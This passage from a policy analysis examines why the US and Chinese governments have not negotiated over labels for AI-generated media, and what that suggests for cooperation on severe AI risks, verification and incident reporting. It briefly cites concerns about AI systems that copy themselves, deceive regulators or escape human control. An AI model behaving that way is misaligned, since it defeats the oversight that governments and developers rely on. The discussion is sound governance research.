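The AI Act and the Code describe what a mark must do without naming a format, so companies could meet European law with a standard they already used. But China's mandatory standard specifies the name and structure of the metadata field, so even a Chinese company that sits on C2PA's steering committee must maintain both formats and pay for any translation between them.

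## Have Washington and Beijing negotiated over labelling?

The American and Chinese governments do not appear to have negotiated over labels for AI-generated media. They came closest in March 2024, when China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly that encouraged countries to develop watermarks and labels that work across borders. Neither government is known to have raised the idea with the other since. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met three times and set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no known account of those meetings mentions labelling.

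### Shared wording in 2023 and 2024

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The declaration notes the risks that AI could manipulate content or generate deceptive content and that the most advanced systems could amplify disinformation. It does not mention labels or watermarks.

The UN resolution went further. The United States drafted it, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. One of its many paragraphs encourages tools and standards that work across countries, including watermarks and labels where technically feasible, so that users can recognise AI-generated content and find out where content came from. China co-sponsored the resolution (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

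Both governments have therefore publicly endorsed roughly what the editor with the ferry picture needs. This required little of them, because the resolution is not binding, specifies no format and gives no organisation the job of choosing one, and both governments were already working on labels at home.

Less than two months later, on 14 May 2024, the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. They issued no joint statement. In its account, the United States said the delegations had exchanged views on AI safety and risk management, and that it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither account mentioned labelling.

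At a summit in Seoul the following week, a Chinese company and its American competitors made the same promise about labelling. China did not join the governments' statement there, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the accompanying corporate pledges. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed them too. The signatories promised, among other things, to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. Like the 2023 pledge to the White House, this one did not specify which format to use.

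In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution on AI, which China drafted and the United States co-sponsored. It is about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and it does not appear to contain a comparable paragraph on labels.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, calls this the most significant advance from otherwise modest discussions. The leaders also spoke in general terms about AI safety and international cooperation, but they did not discuss labels.

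### What China has proposed to other countries

Xi launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for AI technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. It does not call for mandatory labels.

The AI Safety Governance Framework, published in Chinese and English in September 2024, comes closer. TC260, the committee behind China's practice guides on labelling, presented it as a way to carry out Xi's initiative. The framework calls for rules and standards on visible and machine-readable labels for AI output, so that users can judge where information came from. China made the system it outlines mandatory the following year. The framework does not offer to read other countries' labels or invite those countries to design a common one.

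### The three meetings of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The White House presented the visit mainly as a commercial success. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with the stability the summit would bring to businesses and consumers.

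By July the two sides were planning a September session on the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and the tensions caused by competition over AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times expected frontier models and intellectual property protection to top the agenda when the presidents met.

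The session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence and gives no agenda. China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Labelling could have come up without being reported, but the officials named as leading the talks were responsible for trade and finance, while China's main labelling regulator is the CAC.

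Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. The seventh item sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The list includes minor matters, such as welcoming two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, but does not mention labelling, provenance or disinformation.

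Bessent described the plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. None of the reported remarks concerned labelling.

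The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The phrase is vague enough to cover labelling, but nothing suggests that he had labelling in mind. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he described a shared interest in superintelligence but did not define the term. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

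The American and Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings differ on several points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What to call the technology | The two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |
| The next session of the dialogue | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Limits on AI, after Shenzhen | Trump: the leaders agreed that guardrails were needed | No mention of guardrails; Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks |
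| Military decisions, after Shenzhen | Bessent: the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military use |

The September wording comes from the two governments' statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the agreement on a name. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of Shenzhen. Bessent made his statement on television the day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

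Most of these differences are small, and the one over dates hardly matters. Such differences would matter more in a labelling agreement, because engineers on both sides would need the same definition of terms such as "AI-altered". Here the two governments did not publicly use the same name for AI.

According to the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi also said that cooperation against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. That could lead to cooperation on labelling. Fraudsters use cloned voices and faked video, so police forces that work together on such cases would have a practical reason to read each other's labels, though nobody is known to have proposed this.

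### Dong Ting's three proposals

In *Beyond Accusation*, written in June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, Dong Ting reports that disinformation "has barely entered the conversation" between the two countries, and that when it does come up it is usually as an accusation. She bases this on years of observing their dialogues on AI. The two governments had held only one official session on AI by then, in Geneva, so much of her evidence probably comes from unofficial meetings between experts rather than from talks between diplomats.

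Her first proposal is to add a procedure for fast-moving information incidents to the two countries' existing crisis communications. It would give both sides a few hours to consult and verify before either responded politically. Dong's model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took close to twelve hours to receive and decode. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which their leaders used during wars in 1967, 1971 and 1973. Dong credits the hotline with giving leaders more time on several occasions, though it settled none of the Cold War's basic disputes.

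If the picture of the burning ferry spread in China with a caption that blamed an American warship, the public would be angry within hours, but a professional forensic check could take days or weeks. Under Dong's procedure, Chinese officials would ask Washington where its ships had been, and only then make a statement. They could compare the answer with their own radar and satellite records, and would not have to believe it.

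The second proposal is for interoperable provenance standards, which Dong wants so that each side can trace where a video came from and whether anyone has altered it. Content Credentials can support both tasks when the record is intact, but the AIGC field would often help only with tracing the source. Neither format would expose a government that was hiding its own work, because its operatives would strip the label or use a tool that never added one. Readable labels would help more when a prankster or a commercial account had made the fake with an ordinary app, because officials could see from them that the other government was not necessarily behind it.

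Dong's third proposal is that each country publish more of its authoritative records and primary documents online in machine-readable form. She expects influence operations to increasingly target AI models, because people now ask chatbots about Taiwan or trade disputes, and poor material on the web today may resurface in chatbots' answers years later. This proposal is the most open to abuse, because a government's official record of a clash at sea may itself be propaganda. If two governments published rival versions in bulk, chatbots' answers would not necessarily become more accurate.

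Three months after Dong's article, the two governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. If they decided that a dangerous fake video counted, they could use the channel to carry out much of Dong's first proposal. According to the September list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which would give them another way to communicate about a fake involving a warship.

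### Unofficial dialogues

Researchers have addressed labelling more directly than diplomats have. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents to find topics the two countries might discuss productively. They found "significant overlap" on the need for provenance and labelling, and moderate overlap on watermarking, which they define as partial agreement with important differences. They recommended that C2PA either include Chinese companies in its discussions or open a separate track with them. Some Chinese companies have since taken part in C2PA, without any visible help from either government.

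The common ground may have shrunk since Siddiqui and colleagues did their analysis in spring 2024. Much of the American material they used came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. They also left out state laws, so they did not count the overlap between China's rules and California's, which now matters more.

The best-known unofficial talks have focused on larger dangers than unlabelled media. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from both countries called in separate statements for coordinated action on AI risks and for "red lines" against AI systems that copy themselves or deceive regulators. For a dialogue between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Siddiqui and colleagues suggested topics such as registering AI models. Camp and Bachman set out four ways to continue cooperation: talks on military AI, a summit, expert dialogues,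 and work with allies such as Britain and Japan. None of the four is specifically about labelling, though technical experts could raise it in the expert dialogues.

After the November 2023 summit, Brookings proposed that expert teams explore how to make the two countries' labels compatible. This remains the clearest American counterpart to Dong's proposal. No unofficial dialogue appears to have published a plan for doing it, but some may have discussed labels, since participants often keep such meetings private.

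### Why is labelling missing from the talks?

Neither government has explained why they left labelling out of their talks, and neither is known to have refused a proposal from the other to discuss it. Any explanation has to be inferred from what they did discuss and what they stood to gain.

The best-supported explanation is that other subjects mattered more. The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and the dispute over chips was unresolved when the leaders parted, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Another dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's output. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The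 Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique, as Reuters describes in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The presidents also discussed military AI.

Low priority is only part of the explanation, because the list of results included small items such as pandas. Small items usually make such a list because an official or industry has prepared them and wants the credit. American farmers wanted the Chinese purchases discussed in Shenzhen, and exporters in both countries wanted lower tariffs. No company is known to have asked either government for compatible labels, and few had much reason to because the two markets are so separate. This lack of demand is fairly well documented. It is conjecture that demand would have put labelling on the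 agenda, although many technical subjects enter trade talks that way.

Dong attributes the lack of talks to mutual accusation, and there is evidence to support accusations by both sides. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that a Chinese influence network had used its models. The next month Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts in the Philippines to discredit a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. Officials who suspect each other of running such campaigns may see little point in discussing honest labels, and either side might worry that a promise on synthetic media would restrict its own operations. But accusations do not always prevent talks. The United States accused Chinese companies of distillation, and the two governments still discussed it. Suspicion probably explains the tone of exchanges about disinformation better than it explains the absence of talks on file formats.

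A deeper difference is that Chinese regulators use labels partly to trace and control content, while the First Amendment limits what an American government can order people to label. This would make a common legal duty hard to write, but it would matter much less to a mapping between two metadata formats, which would impose no duty on anyone. The two governments also endorsed the same paragraph on labelling in 2024 despite this difference. No published account shows an official on either side raising it as an obstacle, so this explanation is also conjecture.

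The lack of a US federal rule is a firmer obstacle to mutual recognition, since China has no American legal label to recognise. The two national governments also worked on detailed labelling standards at the same time for only about four months, from September 2024, when China published its draft rules, to the following January, when Biden's order lapsed. The Biden-Xi meeting that produced the nuclear statement took place in that period. Camp and Bachman also saw signs in early 2025 that the new administration might move away from multilateral governance, which made it unlikely to promote the UN paragraph that its predecessor had drafted.

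Still, governments can discuss a subject even if one of them has no law on it. The Trump administration oversees frontier models through a voluntary accord with six companies, yet Bessent expected to compare testing practices with China. American officials could likewise compare labelling practices, drawing on NIST's report and California's experience.

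## What does this record predict for higher-stakes AI safety?

The labelling record is weak evidence that the United States and China will struggle to cooperate on severe AI risks. Their label formats remain unconnected, but neither government is known to have tried to connect them. Choosing a common format also differs from restraining dangerous AI development, where each side could gain by cheating in secret. The record is more useful for planning incident reports, safety tests and inspections, where the two countries may still have time to agree on formats.

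### The pessimistic argument

Severe AI risks include losing control of an advanced system and AI helping someone to build a biological weapon. A pessimist could argue from labels to these risks as follows:

1. Making AI labels compatible was easy compared with cooperating on severe risks.
2. The United States and China had the chance to do it, and no shared system emerged.
3. Countries that fail at an easy form of cooperation are less likely to succeed at a harder one.
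4. The two countries are therefore less likely to cooperate on severe risks than we would otherwise have thought.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the same pattern across AI policy. It argues that every major power professes support for "responsible AI", but that the idea of an arms race leads them to deregulate at home and engage only weakly abroad. Labelling fits the claim about weak engagement abroad, since the US and China both endorsed a UN paragraph on labels and then took no visible joint action on it. The claim about deregulation at home does not fit, because China made labels compulsory in the middle of the AI race and California did the same for hidden marks.

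### Was it easy, and did anyone try?

Labelling synthetic media was fairly easy to engineer and put few secrets at risk. Bucknall and colleagues class methods for identifying AI-generated content as part of verification research, one of the two areas they judge less challenging for rivals to work on together.

The pessimist's argument works only if two countries capable of cooperating would probably have built a shared system. There are good reasons to doubt that, even if building one would have taken little effort. Most companies served one market or the other and had little use for both formats, and no American agency could commit the country's companies to a standard.

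Outside experts proposed compatible labels, but the US and Chinese governments do not appear to have negotiated over them. It is therefore misleading to say that the two countries failed to coordinate, because that suggests they tried. We can't infer much from this record about whether they would cooperate on higher-stakes AI safety.

The lack of an attempt could still be a bad sign, because governments on good terms probably start more joint projects, including minor ones.

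### Does difficulty run along one scale?

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on hard problems while leaving easier ones unsolved, which weakens the pessimistic argument that failure at an easy task predicts failure at a harder one. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons, while their colour televisions used incompatible standards. West Germany, an American ally, used a third standard. The two superpowers later worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping arms control agreements along.

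Political scientists have a more general reason to doubt that there is one scale. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguishes two situations in which self-interested states do better by deciding jointly. In one, they want to avoid a bad outcome, such as aircraft following conflicting rules, but may disagree about which rule to adopt. In the other, they would all gain if everyone showed restraint, but each is tempted not to.

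Choosing a label format is an example of the first kind. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Choosing a format | China uses Content Credentials | China uses the AIGC field |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses Content Credentials** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US uses the AIGC field** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each side prefers its own format but would rather share the other's than have two that don't match. Once they share a format, neither gains by leaving it. If both used Content Credentials and China switched to the AIGC field alone, China's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing, because a country that leaves is immediately worse off even if nobody retaliates.

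The two sides can still disagree over which format to share. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, finds that such disputes have dominated international communications. Countries have disagreed over "which point along the Pareto frontier should be chosen", meaning which of several efficient arrangements to adopt when each favours different countries. He explains the outcomes by the countries' interests and relative power. Countries did create joint rules for dividing the radio spectrum, because two transmitters on one frequency interfere with each other and no country could solve that problem alone.

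Labels create much less pressure of this kind. China can run its system at home whatever American companies do, so the table may exaggerate the benefit of sharing a format. Suppose that adopting the other side's format lowers a country's payoff by 1.5 points because of new software and lost control. China would then get 0.5 from joining the American format and 1 from keeping its own, and the United States would face the same choice in reverse. Both would keep their own formats, as they did, even without any mistrust or broken promise.

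Restraint in dangerous AI development has a different structure:

| Restraining development | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark based on game theory, similarly treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the dilemma by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for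 safety then becomes less secure if its rival keeps going.

Verification can make restraint the better choice. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the other side then races too, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. That is less than the 3 from restraint once *p* exceeds one third. But if inspections reduce each side's payoff by more than 2 points, both would do better to race than to accept them.

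*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI together. In the model, cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster and leaves its rival less time to respond. In an example with illustrative inputs, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but under 6 months two years later. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

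Choosing a label format involves nothing closely comparable to this. A company can test within minutes whether its software reads a file, and nobody gains by secretly using the wrong format. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the labelling record about whether either government would let inspectors into its data centres.

However, Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every international agreement involves both of the problems shown in the two tables, which weakens the contrast between them. States first have to bargain over which version of a deal to adopt, and then they have to enforce it. To pause dangerous AI, China and the United States would have to agree on what to pause, who would inspect and when the pause would end, and they would probably prefer different answers. They already disagree about the UN's role in overseeing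 AI, as Camp and Bachman note.

There is no sign that China and the United States bargained over a metadata field for labelling synthetic media. If they had tried and failed to agree on one, the record would partly support pessimism about higher-stakes AI safety, because they might also fail to agree on a definition of "frontier model" and then never reach enforcement.

### How far should the record move a forecast?

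Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a probability. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose we start 30% confident that China and the United States can cooperate on severe AI risks. Suppose also that the chance of no shared labelling standard emerging by now was 70% if they can cooperate and 95% if they can't.

No shared standard has emerged. The updated probability that they can cooperate is

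(0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21 ÷ 0.875 = 0.24.

Confidence falls from 30% to 24%. The change is small because we expected to see no shared standard in either case. With the same inputs, a shared standard would have raised confidence from 30% to 72%.

| Starting confidence | Chance of no standard if they can cooperate | Chance of no standard if they can't | Updated confidence |
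|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 95% | 24% |
| 30% | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| 30% | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| 30% | 30% | 95% | 12% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| 10% | 70% | 95% | 8% |

The estimate depends most on the chance that two countries able to cooperate would still have no shared labelling standard. If they would almost certainly have built one, that chance is 30% or lower, and the lack of a standard is reason to be much more pessimistic about cooperation on AI safety. If nobody had a reason to build one, the chance is 90% or more, and the lack of a standard should hardly change the forecast. The lack of commercial demand supports the higher figure.

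Whether anyone tried matters just as much. Suppose there was a 40% chance of a serious attempt, whether or not the two countries can cooperate on severe risks, and that an attempt would have succeeded 75% of the time if they can and 12.5% of the time if they can't. These figures produce the same 70% and 95% as before. Confidence that they can cooperate should fall to 11% if we learn that they tried and failed, but stay at 30% if we learn that they never tried.

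A pessimist can reply that countries unable to cooperate are also less likely to try. If such countries would try 20% of the time, and countries able to cooperate 40% of the time, then learning that nobody tried lowers confidence that they can cooperate from 30% to 24%. The absence of an attempt therefore counts against cooperation only to the extent that a better relationship would have made one more likely. Counting the missing standard, the missing talks and the missing translation table as three separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake, because the lack of demand probably explains all of them.

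### Do severe risks make cooperation easier?

Optimists can reply that the two countries share a stronger interest in avoiding a catastrophe than in labelling, because a catastrophe would harm both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation would reduce the dangers of an AI race enough to change the countries' incentives. They raise the value of mutual restraint in their payoff table from 3 to 5. With the same change in the restraint table above, a country whose rival restrains does best by restraining too, since it gets 5 instead of the 4 it would get by racing, but racing is still the best choice against a rival that races.

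The outcome then depends on trust. If a country thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is worth 5*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 1, so the country should choose restraint only if *q* is above one half. The labelling record is little help in estimating *q*, because neither government is known to have broken a promise to the other about labels.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more detailed version of this result. They model two countries that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and they assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four outcomes are possible:

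- If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does.
- With somewhat less fear, each will pause only if it expects the other to.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.
- If both fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues think that fear of catastrophe is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. But their model depends on what the two governments believe, and a poll of Americans is poor evidence of what leaders in Beijing or Washington believe. A stronger shared interest in avoiding catastrophe can make an agreement more valuable, but higher stakes also make it more dangerous to trust a rival who might cheat. Stein argues that the stakes in international politics are usually so high that, without a formal agreement,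 fear of exploitation will lead states to defect.

The other optimistic reply is based on the statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in November 2024. They agreed on it without a common file format or shared detector, so technical compatibility can't be a precondition for agreement on severe risks.

The two leaders' nuclear statement shows that they can publicly agree on a limit, but not that they would accept one that required them to give up an advantage. Neither government appears to have wanted to let an AI system decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The statement also included no way to check compliance. Inspectors would need access to nuclear command systems, which are among the most closely guarded systems either country has.

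The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is better evidence for optimism, because it requires officials to act. The governments agreed to it while their labels were still unconnected, so they did not have to complete the easier task of connecting them first. The channel's value will depend on whether they use it when an incident is embarrassing.

### Which topics does research favour?

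Siddiqui and colleagues compared the two countries' policy and company documents by reading them line by line in the original languages and coding 430 passages by the risk or type of governance they discussed. Two researchers then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not formally measure how consistently the coders worked.

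| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; unexplainable systems | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarking |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; liability; trial schemes; controls on inputs such as data and computing power |

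Watermarking received the same "moderate" grade for overlap as model evaluations and dangerous capabilities, but it led to no known joint work between the governments. The grade is therefore no reason to expect joint work on the other topics. Siddiqui and colleagues caution that common ground does not necessarily show where dialogue would be most valuable. The weak overlap on controlling computing power is more worrying, because a verified pause would probably depend on counting and inspecting chips.

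The details also matter more than the grades. Chinese and American documents both discuss AI that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but one Chinese standard mentioned these weapons in an early draft and not in a later one. Documents from both countries also raise concerns about models that copy themselves or escape human control, though American documents do so much more often.

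Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work to find where cooperation would be least risky. They considered whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judged cooperation to be easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

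| Area | Example of a danger | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the method openly and pay people to find flaws |
| Protocols and best practices | Countries use standard-setting to favour their own industries | Write down what both sides already know |
| Shared infrastructure | Someone uses shared computing power to build harmful systems | Share high-level testing software instead |
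| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities help a rival improve its own | Test less sensitive properties, such as bias |

These are judgements by researchers who did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation or the political demand for it. Labelling is a useful check on their approach because it involved little risk, yet the governments still did not take it up as a topic for cooperation. Besides common ground and low risk, a promising topic needs an organisation with a reason to do the work and the authority to finish it. Safety standards for ordinary AI products might meet that condition, since companies that sell in both countries would save money if one test counted in both. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend technical talks on such standards, kept separate from national security.

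### Lessons for incident reports, evaluations and inspections

The clearest lesson is that countries should agree on formats before their rules become difficult to change. Once China had made the AIGC field compulsory and American companies had built Content Credentials into their products, connecting the two required changing finished systems or building a way to translate between them. Neither government has yet published a reporting form for the incident channel. A common form would take little work now and much more after each country has built its own procedures.

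The form would have to begin with a definition, because the two governments do not yet use the same name for the technology. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, which types are serious enough to report, and who should receive which information. The label formats suggest three further details:

- The form should separate what happened from how sure the sender is. The label formats are hard to convert partly because only China's records certainty. A report that an AI system broke into a power company's network needs one entry for the break-in and another for whether it is confirmed or suspected.
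- Each report should carry a digital signature, since a forged incident report could do far more harm than a forged label.
- Officials should practise using the channel, because a report can arrive without anyone acting on it, as many marks did on American platforms. A test report would show whether the message reaches someone who understands it and can act.

Agreeing early can make a poor design permanent. Fearon adds that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they may bargain over its terms. A trial version that expires after two years would reduce both problems. States have little temptation to cheat on the layout of a form, so a short agreement would be safe. A short agreement would be riskier for restraint in AI development, where the prospect of future cooperation gives each side a reason to keep its promises.

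China and the United States should agree on what their safety evaluations measure before they compare scores. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a Chinese set of safety tests that places hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. Such a test mainly checks whether a model produces forbidden material. Biden's executive order focused on how much more AI would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing obvious requests and still give a skilled chemist useful help with individual steps in making a weapon. If both countries reported only that a model had "passed chemical safety testing", they could mean different things.

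A shared evaluation report should state what the test measured, which model version the testers used and how hard they tried to draw out its abilities. The testers would not have to reveal their most sensitive techniques. Bucknall and colleagues consider high-level testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, much safer to share than methods for finding dangerous abilities.

Verifying an international AI agreement needs stronger protection than labelling has. A label usually has to withstand only careless platforms, pranksters or fraudsters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Metadata that a company writes about itself would be useless against such an opponent, because the company could leave out whatever its government wanted to hide.

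Who controls the checking tool also matters, as it does with Google's SynthID. If one country controlled the only tool for checking its data centres, the other would have little reason to believe the results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China, therefore supports each country's own verification of compliance alongside shared arrangements.

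Checks also have to work quickly. In Gan's example, cooperation breaks down once a country has less than about seven months to respond to secret development, so an inspection that found it after a year would come too late. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. Engineers therefore need to start work on inspection methods well before leaders are ready to sign an agreement that depends on them.
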